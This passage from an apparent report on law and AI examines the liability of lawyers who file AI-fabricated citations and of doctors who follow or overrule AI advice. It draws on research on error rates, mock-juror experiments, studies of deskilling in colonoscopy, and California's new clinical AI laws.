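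Lawyers need not tell clients about every use of AI, but they must if the client asks, if the terms of the engagement require it, or if the output will influence a significant decision, as when AI estimates the chance of winning. The ABA reasons that clients would want to know whether their lawyer is exercising judgement or deferring to a machine. This is close to the view that doctors should tell patients when AI ranks their treatment options but need not when it corrects the grammar in a letter.

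### Disclosing AI or verifying citations

Many American judges responded to *Mata* by issuing orders on AI. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) counts more than 100, ranging from bans on AI-generated filings to requirements to disclose AI use.

Several newer rules concern the citations instead. One state supreme court now requires filers to verify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Demir describes a similar proposal from California's State Bar. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The Fifth Circuit considered but declined to adopt an AI certification rule for its whole region.

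There is little evidence on whether disclosure orders have reduced the number of fake citations, but there is good reason to doubt that they have, because a careless lawyer is likely to be careless about disclosure too. Suppose lawyers use AI for 500 of 1,000 filings, and 20 of those 500, but none of the others, contain an invented case. Careful lawyers disclose AI use in 90% of their 480 AI-assisted filings, and careless lawyers in 40% of their 20. Of the 440 filings with a disclosure, 8 (1.8%) would contain an invented case, compared with 12 (2.1%) of the 560 without one. A judge who checked only the disclosed filings would miss 12 of the 20 filings with invented cases.

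Lawyers may also use AI without realising it. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about an English prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response to an ordinary internet search. A verification rule covers her without anyone having to decide whether she "used AI". It also covers human mistakes, which AI-checking software has found in briefs written before LLMs existed.

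Disclosure is much more useful once somebody has found an error. In *Lnu*, the appeals court told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and "disclose its source". The judges wrote that they might have imposed lesser sanctions if the lawyers in that case had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they corrected the filing. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge fined two lawyers but not a third, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors.

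### When checking costs more than it saves

The best-known error rates for legal AI are out of date, because all the products tested have since changed. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) recounts a study published in 2024 in which general-purpose models gave false information on 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2) of questions about federal cases. Magesh and colleagues later found error rates of 17% to 33% for research tools sold to lawyers, some of which the makers had advertised as free of hallucinations.

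In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. About 25% of citations were false with the earliest models, 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The researchers counted only citations to non-existent cases and citations whose case name and reference did not match, so the full error rates are higher. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones.

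Low error rates add up over a whole brief. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation when the error rate is 1.23%, and a 74% chance when it is 6.57%.

Demir's experiment shows what can happen when no case supports the lawyer's argument, which may have been Schwartz's situation. Each question contained a passage from a court opinion and a choice of descriptions of what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir removed the right description, so that "none" became the correct answer. On those questions, six LLMs chose a wrong description 38% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. They were mostly cheap models running with little reasoning, so stronger ones may do better. The most cautious system, a model built to give probabilities instead of text, chose a wrong description 30% of the time, but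 it answered "none" to 26% of the questions that included the right description.

AI saves a lawyer time only if producing and checking the draft takes less time than working unaided. Let $D$ be the hours needed to write a brief unaided and $A$ the hours needed to get a draft from AI and edit it. The draft has $n$ citations, each takes $c$ hours to check, a share $f$ of them fail, and replacing a failed one takes $r$ hours. AI saves time when

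$$A + n(c + f r) < D$$

Suppose the brief would take a lawyer ten hours to write unaided, and the AI draft takes one. The draft cites 20 cases. Reading enough of a case to check it takes 20 minutes, and replacing a bad one takes 45. If 5% of the cases are bad, the total is about 8.4 hours, and the lawyer saves more than an hour and a half. If 25% are bad, the total is about 11.4 hours, longer than writing the brief unaided. The two methods take the same time when about 16% of the cases are bad.

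Checking only that each case exists might take two minutes, or 40 minutes for all 20. The lawyer would then seem to save more than eight hours, but would not catch any real case that doesn't support the argument. A lawyer working without AI reads the cases while finding them. AI can save time on finding cases and writing about them, but the lawyer still has to read them.

Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and had it examine excerpts from briefs, some with errors the researchers had inserted. Its checks drew on outside records, unlike Schwartz's question to ChatGPT. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. A lawyer could use such a system to decide which citations to read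 first, but would still have to read the rest.

Randomised trials suggest that lawyers can save time overall. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) had law students complete six tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. Both systems improved productivity significantly in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. Students using o1-preview produced some hallucinations, while those using Vincent AI produced about as many as those without AI. The students didn't have to sign their work and file it in court, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain would remain after a full check.

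A lawyer can also be tempted to skip the check when it is worth doing. At $300 an hour, reading the 20 cases costs $2,000. A fine of $3,000, the median in Vaquill's count, would outweigh that cost only if the chance of being fined were above two thirds. The real chance is surely lower, so lawyers who check must do so mainly out of professional pride, fear of suspension or concern for the client. The temptation is stronger for lawyers who charge a flat fee, because they pay for the checking themselves instead of billing the client for the hours.

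An unchecked brief leaves much of the work to the other side and the court, who have to search for cases that don't exist. People without a lawyer might file nothing without AI, so using it can be worthwhile for them even if checking the citations is slow. But they often have no access to commercial databases and may not know that AI invents cases. CourtListener, a free archive, helps them find out whether a decision exists, but doesn't always help them understand it.

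### Which choices belong to the client

Under the ABA's model rules, the client sets the aims of a case and decides whether to settle. A criminal defendant also decides whether to plead guilty, testify or give up a jury trial. The lawyer usually chooses the legal arguments and the research methods, after consulting the client. Using AI to search for cases is normally a research method, so it does not need the client's agreement.

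When AI estimates what a case is worth, the estimate becomes part of the client's decision. Suppose the other side offers a client $45,000. At trial she would win either $100,000 or nothing, and the trial would cost her $10,000 either way. On average, a trial is better than the offer if her chance of winning is above 55%. A program estimates her chance at 60%, but people with claims like hers have won only half the time when it gave that figure. A client who hears "60%" may turn down an offer she should accept. The lawyer should tell her where the estimate came from and how reliable the program has been. He should also ask what losing would mean for her, since someone who would lose her home might sensibly take the $45,000 even with a 70% chance of winning.

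Clients can also refuse AI, but as with patients, some refusals take more work to honour than others. A client may prefer to pay for the extra hours, or may insist on AI to keep the bill down.

A patient can accept a risk to her own health, but a client cannot agree to unchecked citations, because the duty to verify also protects the judge and the other side, who have not agreed to the risk. A client on a small budget can ask for a shorter brief that cites five cases instead of 20, provided the lawyer reads all five.

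The client suffers if the lawyer doesn't check the cases in a brief. The defendant in *Flycatcher* lost by default this way. Asking who will read the cases before the brief is filed protects a client more than asking whether the lawyer uses AI, because nobody read them in *Mata* or *Flycatcher*.

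## The radiologist who overrules the AI: experiments on legal blame

Judges penalised the lawyers in *Mata* and *Flycatcher* for trusting AI output they should have checked. A radiologist can face the opposite accusation, that she wrongly disagreed with the software about a scan. An experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, tested how jurors might treat her.

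### What mock jurors decided

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits and decided whether the radiologist was liable. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied whether the case mentioned AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. The table shows the results for the brain bleed case.

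| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Jurors have some reason to be harsher when the AI found the bleed, because the bleed was detectable and the radiologist had a warning. But they hear only about that one correct alarm, not about the false alarms she was right to dismiss. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. The software flags 45 of those and 95 healthy scans, so about two thirds of its alarms are false. A radiologist looks again at every flagged scan and dismisses 90 of the false alarms and three of the real ones. She was right in 97% of the cases where she overruled the software.

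Telling jurors what share of the alarms are false would help them see this. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors who were told the AI's error rates judged radiologists who had disagreed with it less harshly. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and sympathise more with the radiologist once they know the AI makes mistakes.

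This explains less well why error rates also helped radiologists who had agreed with the AI. Participants judging those radiologists learned the false omission rate, the share of scans cleared by the AI that contain an abnormality. The AI's agreement is a poor excuse if it often misses bleeds, but if it rarely does, jurors could reason that a bleed it missed must have been hard to see. That is a better argument for the radiologist than sympathy.

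Disclosing an AI system's performance in court requires the same care as in a clinic. An error rate from another hospital, or from an earlier version of the software, may be a poor guide to the reliability of the disputed alarm. The figures can also help the patient's side, since a radiologist will find it harder to justify dismissing an alarm if the system's alarms are nearly always right.

### Reading the scan twice

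In March 2026 the same group published a follow-up in Nature Health, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged a brain scan and the radiologist had wrongly found no bleeding. In the scenario, the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Some participants read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's answer, while others read that she had examined it both before and after.

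*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a preprint, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the images had been read once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) when they had been read twice. The lower figure is about the same as in the first experiment when nobody mentioned AI. AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether a second reading would also help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

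Examining a scan twice is evidence of care, and jurors are entitled to consider it, but it may not prevent many errors. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer were no more accurate overall. Double readings take more of radiologists' time, and they could therefore do more to protect a hospital from lawsuits than to improve the accuracy of its patients' diagnoses.

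### Following or rejecting treatment advice

To hold a doctor liable for an injury, a patient must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent professional, and that this caused the injury. Courts traditionally measured the standard by custom, meaning what other doctors normally do. Courts in some American states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, which leaves doctors more room to depart from custom.

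In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that this standard would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. If doctors are safe when they follow normal practice, the "safest" way to use AI is as a confirmatory tool, as quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. The scholars saw this as a loss, because a system that is better than doctors will sometimes recommend something a doctor wouldn't have done.

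Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the prediction on a representative sample of American adults and included 1,356 of them in the main analysis. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a dose five times as large. Her doctor either followed the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

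Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts have no lay juries in such cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the physicians stood in for those experts. The table gives the average ratings, where higher ratings mean less blame.

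| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All four groups judged the doctor most harshly when she rejected standard advice and gave an unusual dose, since she had departed from both custom and the AI's recommendation. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, rejecting it did not clearly protect the doctor from blame. The Americans surveyed in 2020 rated the doctor who accepted it slightly higher, and in the later samples ratings of the two decisions were statistically equivalent. Price and colleagues therefore seem to have been wrong about jurors, at least when a hospital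 already uses the system routinely.

Tobia and colleagues expected the incentive to accept AI advice to grow as AI became more common. The American figures don't show this growth. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice was 1.90 points in 2020 and 0.71 in 2023. The two surveys differed in question wording and recruitment, so the fall may not be real, but the replication is much stronger evidence for the pattern than for the original size of the effect.

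Neither experiment closely resembles a trial. Participants read one short story and heard no expert witnesses, and a rating of 4.74 is not a verdict. Most malpractice claims settle, although a jury's likely verdict affects the terms.

### When blame and the patient's interest diverge

Whether a doctor faces a claim depends on whether the advice was right as well as on what she did with it.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
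|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Patient does well, no claim | Patient harmed, and the AI's right answer is on file |
| Advice wrong | Patient harmed, but the doctor can point to the AI | Patient does well, no claim |

A doctor who correctly overrules the AI gets no legal credit, because nobody sues over an injury that didn't happen. The law affects her only when the patient is harmed. About 75% of the mock jurors held the radiologist liable for rejecting correct advice, compared with 50% for agreeing with wrong advice.

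Let $q$ be the chance that the advice is right when doctor and system disagree, $F$ the chance that a jury holds her liable after she follows wrong advice, and $R$ the chance that it does so after she rejects right advice. If both errors are equally bad for the patient, she should follow the advice when $q$ is above 50%. A doctor who cared only about avoiding a verdict would follow it when $qR > (1-q)F$, which means

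$$q > \frac{F}{F+R}$$

With $F$ = 50% and $R$ = 75%, the threshold is 40%. Suppose the advice is right in 45 of 100 disagreements and every harmed patient sues. If the doctor always follows the advice, she harms 55 patients and would lose about 28 cases. If she always rejects it, she harms 45 patients and would lose about 34. Always following the advice would therefore mean about six fewer lost cases but ten more harmed patients.

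This overstates the pressure on real doctors, who mostly care about their patients and know that few injured people sue. The pressure also disappears when a doctor is extremely confident the advice would cause harm. Tobia and colleagues point out that such a doctor should reject it, even though jurors tend to favour doctors who accept advice.

Telling jurors about error rates would not necessarily fix the incentive. In the brain-bleed case, disclosing the error rate lowered blame for agreeing with the AI by a third, from 50% to about 33%. If it also lowered blame for overruling by a third, from 75% to 50%, the doctor's threshold would stay at 40%. Disclosure removes the distortion only if it lowers blame for overruling by a larger proportion than blame for agreeing.

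The pressure to agree with the AI is greater when it raises an alarm, because following a false alarm seldom leads to a lawsuit. Suppose software marks a spot on each of 100 scans, and the radiologist thinks each spot has a 3% chance of being cancer. By the 10% threshold in the earlier example, these patients would be better off without a biopsy. But if she dismisses all the spots, about three patients will have cancer, and each can cite the AI's mark as evidence. Some hospitals keep these marks permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. If she orders all the biopsies, about 97 people have a needless procedure, and probably none of them sues. Baird told Penn State that such biases discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients suffer the anxiety and discomfort of further tests as a result.

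### Hospitals, developers and the few court decisions

An injured patient could also sue the hospital that chose the software or the company that made it. Few court decisions show how such claims would fare. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, call the signals from case law "somewhat faint". They reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, including some decisions unrelated to healthcare. Their policy brief, *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, sorts the claims by whether they concern defects in software that manages care or resources, doctors' use of software in treatment decisions, or software that malfunctioned.

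Contracts can move responsibility back to the clinic. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, by the law firm HLC, describes *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a case about a program for preventing heart disease. The court relied on a software licence that left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans. HLC also suggests that developers can reduce their legal risk by making clear in marketing and training that the software only assists a doctor's independent judgement. According to the 2020 article *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, courts in Britain and Ireland seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable.

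A patient who sues the developer also has a harder case to prove. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review, explains that opaque software makes it hard to establish what caused an error. The patient may need to show that a defect produced the wrong output and that the doctor would have decided differently without it. European law makes part of this easier because, as *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* explains, a patient suing over defective medical equipment need not prove that anyone was at fault.

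Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for harm from AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be responsible, and another 41% wanted to share responsibility with the manufacturer.

Avoiding AI altogether may also be legally risky. Stanford HAI (2024), which published Mello and Guha's brief, notes that older decision-support software has helped healthcare organisations prevent injuries and malpractice claims, so courts could eventually see a refusal to adopt new tools as harmful.

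### Can a doctor answer for an error she could not detect?

Some people worry that under these arrangements the doctor will take the blame for mistakes she couldn't have noticed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. On this argument, it is fair to blame people only for errors they could reasonably have caught. Doctors often can't catch AI errors, as the experiments with biased models and failing systems showed. But the patient's lawyer sues the doctor because she signed the report and, under the developer's licence, the decision was hers.

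The usual reply is that a doctor can't delegate professional judgement. Patients rely on a licensed person who owes them duties and who decides how much weight to give any source of advice. Peter LoDuca, the lawyer who signed the brief in *Mata* without reading its cases, couldn't excuse himself by saying that a colleague had done the research. If "the AI said so" were a complete defence, a busy radiologist would have little reason to look at the scan. California has begun to write into statute the principle that clinicians must keep their own judgement.

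The reply is right about the duty to judge, but that duty doesn't mean the doctor should be liable for every error. LoDuca could have looked up the cases. A radiologist can see that a mark lies on a rib and not in the lung, but she can't see from one scan that the software has become less accurate since its last update. The hospital could find that out by comparing the software's output with later diagnoses. The developer could tell the hospital that it never tested the software on children.

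Under negligence law, a doctor who took reasonable care is not liable even if she was wrong. But if no competent doctor could have caught the error, and the patient can't prove what went wrong inside the software, nobody pays. When an automated system causes harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, philosophers call this a "responsibility gap". Holding the doctor liable anyway would compensate the patient but do little to prevent the next error, since she couldn't have avoided this one. Making the developer or hospital liable regardless of fault would also compensate the patient, and would put the cost on someone able to test the system.

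### Keeping the skill to overrule

Doctors can meet a duty to exercise judgement only if they keep the skill it requires. The best-known evidence on whether AI erodes that skill comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

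Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews the results for 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at every centre, though by very different amounts. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on AI.

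The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the fall. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Zhou adds that it is unclear how patients came to be in the later group. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised detection. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the missed growths may have been mostly less dangerous.

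Some loss of skill could be worth accepting if the software finds enough extra growths. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. If AI raises detection by eight points when it is on, and the loss of skill lowers it by six when it is off, patients as a group gain once doctors use AI in more than about 43% of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in the comparison groups of some trials may already have lost skill through using AI. If so, the eight-point figure overstates the gain.

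A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
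|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well after AI as before it. But they had also gained more than a year of practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. Perhaps they never relied on it much, and so were unlikely to lose skill by using it.

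The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken doctors' attention while they are using it regularly, and that the effect wears off once they stop. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on. If so, the greatest risk would be on a day when the software is down or misses something, because doctors would be out of the habit of searching.

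AI might even help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied only six doctors, but reported that those who had trained with such software later did better colonoscopies than those trained without it. None of these studies measured whether a doctor can tell a right mark from a wrong one, a skill a radiologist needs to overrule an alarm. Sánchez found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

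Doctors are nevertheless worried. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 American physicians in January and February. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81% use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, and that 88% are concerned about losing skills. In *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, an article for the AMA's news service, O'Reilly (2026) describes the 88% as having "at least some concern" and adds that 70% are very or somewhat concerned about the skills of today's students and trainees.

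The survey measures the physicians' worry, not their skill, and only 17% of them use AI to help with diagnosis. More use it to summarise research (39%) or write notes and care plans (30%), which put different skills at risk. The physicians put clear rules on liability first among the regulatory actions that would help them trust and adopt AI.

The law may not protect these skills by itself. If the standard of care follows what doctors normally do, and most doctors become worse at reading scans unaided, courts will come to expect less of them. Regular practice without AI may not be enough either. The Polish doctors got plenty of it on the days they worked without AI, and their detection rate still fell. Hospitals could at least check whether their own doctors are declining in the same way. Zhou's hospital already monitors how often each doctor finds adenomas, and a hospital that uses AI could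 calculate that rate separately for examinations done without it.

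## California's clinical AI laws, compared with other rules

Malpractice law applies to a doctor's judgment only after a patient has been hurt. Three California laws on clinical AI apply earlier. AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires a notice on some AI-written messages to patients. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the other two on 30 September 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. AB 1979 concerns clinicians' freedom to disagree with software, and SB 503 concerns software that works less well for some groups of people. Newsom vetoed two other bills the same day, including one that would have protected clinicians who overrule AI.

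### AB 3030: which messages need a notice

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each message must disclose that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human, unless the message is only about appointments or bills. The notice goes at the top of a letter or email and stays on the screen during an online chat or video. In a phone call, the patient must hear it at the start and at the end.

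AB 3030 covers messages but not the medical decisions behind them. If an AI system recommends surgery, and the doctor agrees and tells the patient so in person, the law requires no notice, because AI didn't generate what the doctor said. California's general law on medical practice, the Medical Practice Act, also doesn't require doctors to tell patients that they use AI, according to *Legislative Analysis* (2026) by the Medical Board of California, which licenses and disciplines the state's doctors.

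### Does review remove the reason for a notice?

A message needs no notice if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" it. The reviewer doesn't have to be the patient's own doctor, and the law doesn't define a review or set a minimum time for one. The AI replies in the Duke study would have been exempt because doctors had checked them all.

A good argument for this exemption is that it can help patients identify AI messages that no clinician has read, because only those carry a notice. It also gives hospitals that dislike sending notices a reason to have someone read the drafts. But a patient who doesn't know about the exemption can't tell that a notice means no clinician has read the message, because the notice only has to mention that AI generated it.

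The exemption also treats all reviews alike. Suppose 4% of AI drafts contain a serious mistake. A careful reviewer who catches three quarters of the mistakes lowers the rate to 1%, while a hurried one who catches a tenth lowers it only to 3.6%. Neither reviewer's messages need a notice, so the hurried reviewer's patients get messages almost as risky as unreviewed ones, but with no notice.

The Duke patients seemed to believe that the doctor had written any message without a label, and even a perfect review doesn't correct that belief. Careful review removes most of the reason to warn patients about errors, but not the reason to be honest about who wrote the message. AB 3030 allows hospitals to add a line such as "AI drafted this message and Dr T. checked it", which would address both concerns.

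The exemption also makes the law hard to enforce. State licensing agencies can act against hospitals and clinics, and the medical boards can act against doctors, but an unlabelled AI message looks the same whether a nurse read it carefully or nobody did. AB 3030 doesn't require hospitals to publish how many AI messages they send or how many of those a person has read, so outsiders can't tell how well hospitals comply.

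### AB 1979: from a ban to an ability

AB 1979 began as a much stricter bill. The table shows how its main duty changed.

| Version | What a hospital, clinic or doctor's office would have to do |
|---|---|
| Early draft | Not use AI to replace professional judgment |
| April 2026 | Ensure that no clinical decision is based solely on AI output, and that a professional exercises independent judgment when approving a decision based on it |
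| Enacted | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgment |

The California Hospital Association complained that the early draft would have banned AI tools from any activity involving professional judgment. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the April version, legislators wrote the "based solely" ban to meet objections of this kind. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that they first changed "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise", then deleted that ban too and added "take reasonable steps".

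The change of verb matters most, because a doctor who approves everything without looking still has the ability to exercise judgment but isn't exercising it. Commentators can blur this difference. *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a duty to ensure that the provider "exercises" independent judgment, which is closer to the April version than to the law Newsom signed.

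The enacted text, posted on the bill-tracking website GovBuddy as *AB 1979* (2026), also bans two uses of AI. A clinic may not let AI perform on its own any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or use AI to direct unlicensed staff in such a function. For example, software could not guide a receptionist through a decision that only a nurse or doctor may make. The law doesn't apply to reminders and other communication that involves no professional judgment.

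Enforcement is clearer against doctors than against the institutions that control their working conditions. The medical boards can discipline a doctor who breaks the law, and a licensing board can seek a court order if a violation amounts to practising without a licence. AB 1979 preserves whatever other powers regulators have, but unlike AB 3030 it doesn't name an agency to act against hospitals. The April version would have allowed civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but the enacted version omits them.

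### Sixty approvals in ten minutes

Suppose a clinic's software reads the day's blood tests and proposes a new drug dose for each of 60 patients. The doctor sees the proposals in a list with a button that approves them all. Checking one dose against the patient's record takes two minutes, so checking all 60 would take two hours, but the schedule allows ten minutes. She corrects one dose that looks odd and approves the other 59.

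Under the April version, this would almost certainly have been illegal, because the 59 decisions had no basis except the software's output. Under the enacted version, legality depends more on what the clinic did. The doctor could open any record, but she had time to check only five. A regulator could fairly conclude that the clinic had not taken reasonable steps to preserve her ability to judge. If the clinic had given her two hours and she had pressed the button after ten minutes anyway, the clinic would have a much better defence. A patient harmed by a wrong dose could still claim that the doctor fell below the standard of care.

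The ban on AI performing licensed functions might also apply. The doctor's name is on every prescription, but the software in effect set 59 of the doses. AB 1979 doesn't define "independently perform", so it is unclear how much human involvement is enough.

Approving recommendations in batches can be reasonable. Suppose the software proposes the right dose 97% of the time, and so gets about two of the 60 wrong. If the changes are small and the next blood test would reveal a mistake, the doctor may do more good by spending those two hours with patients. If an overdose could kill, she should check every one. A ban on decisions based solely on AI would have treated both cases alike, and she might have complied by glancing at each patient's age. There was therefore a reasonable case for dropping the ban, but not for replacing it with something as vague as "ability".

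The American Bar Association advises that lawyers can test a program on a sample, which suggests a compromise for the doctor. She could check every large change of dose and ten of the others, chosen at random, each week. The random checks would miss most individual mistakes, but in a year she would have 520, enough to estimate an error rate of about 3% to within 1.5 percentage points. That would help her judge whether to trust the software. However, AB 1979 refers to judgment in the care of "a patient", so a regulator might want her to give each patient more attention than this.

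A clinic could test whether its doctors can really judge the software's recommendations by planting wrong doses in a practice list and counting how many they catch in the time they normally have. The share of recommendations they override is less informative, because a low share could mean either good software or inattentive doctors.

Mia Bonta, who wrote AB 1979, cited the experiment in which biased models misled clinicians, and concluded that keeping a human in the loop is no panacea. Her law can protect clinicians from impossible workloads and from rules against overriding AI, but it can't help them notice when the AI is wrong. It therefore would not have helped the clinicians in the experiment, who were free to disagree with the model and had no employer pressing them to agree.

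### Health chatbots and confidentiality

AB 1979 also extends California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act to companies that offer health chatbots. The Act generally forbids health care providers to sell or share medical information, or use it for marketing, without the patient's authorization unless they need to do so to provide care. AB 1979 treats chatbot companies as providers only for this purpose. They won't take on a doctor's other duties or have to tell users how often the chatbot is wrong.

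A chatbot counts as a health chatbot only if the company markets it as facilitating or supporting health services. The Act would protect a woman who describes a lump in her breast to a product sold as a health assistant, but this part of the law wouldn't protect her if she typed the same words into a general-purpose chatbot not marketed for health. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), the confidentiality standards and penalties themselves have not changed.

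The Act contains one older rule about hidden financial interests. When a third party pays a provider to send a patient tailored advice about treating certain serious chronic conditions, the message is exempt from the restrictions on marketing only if it names the payer in at least 14-point type and lets the patient opt out of further messages. This rule seems to cover health chatbot companies too. Patients could learn from the required notice that a message was sponsored, but not that a payment had changed the chatbot's ordinary answers.

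### SB 503: what developers must tell hospitals

SB 503 applies to the same kind of advisory software as AB 1979. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), developers and the hospitals and practices that use their software must make reasonable efforts to identify systems with a known or foreseeable risk of "biased impacts". This means worse access, care or outcomes for people because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Developers must try to reduce the risk, and hospitals must monitor the systems and take proportionate steps to do the same.

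For each system with such a risk, the developer must give the hospital a statement of the system's intended uses and risks. It must also describe how it evaluated the system and summarise the training data, including how well the data represent different groups if that information is available. The developer must provide all this by the time of sale, or earlier if the hospital asks, and again after a significant update.

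This is the closest California comes to requiring performance disclosure, but it has two weaknesses. A developer that makes a reasonable effort and finds no risk of bias doesn't have to give the hospital any of these documents. The law also requires developers to disclose how they evaluated performance, but doesn't expressly require them to disclose the results. In the earlier example, the system was 88% accurate for most patients but 60% accurate for a tenth of them. The hospital might learn that the training data included few people from the smaller group and still not see the 60% figure.

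Monitoring could reveal the problem in a large hospital. Out of 1,000 cases with a confirmed diagnosis, about 100 would come from the group, and the system would be right in about 60 of them. A system that was 88% accurate would almost never do so badly. A small practice with 50 confirmed cases would have about five from the group, and the system would be right in perhaps three of them. An 88% accurate system would do that badly about one time in nine, so the practice could easily dismiss the result as bad luck. Small practices would have to pool their results to notice the problem.

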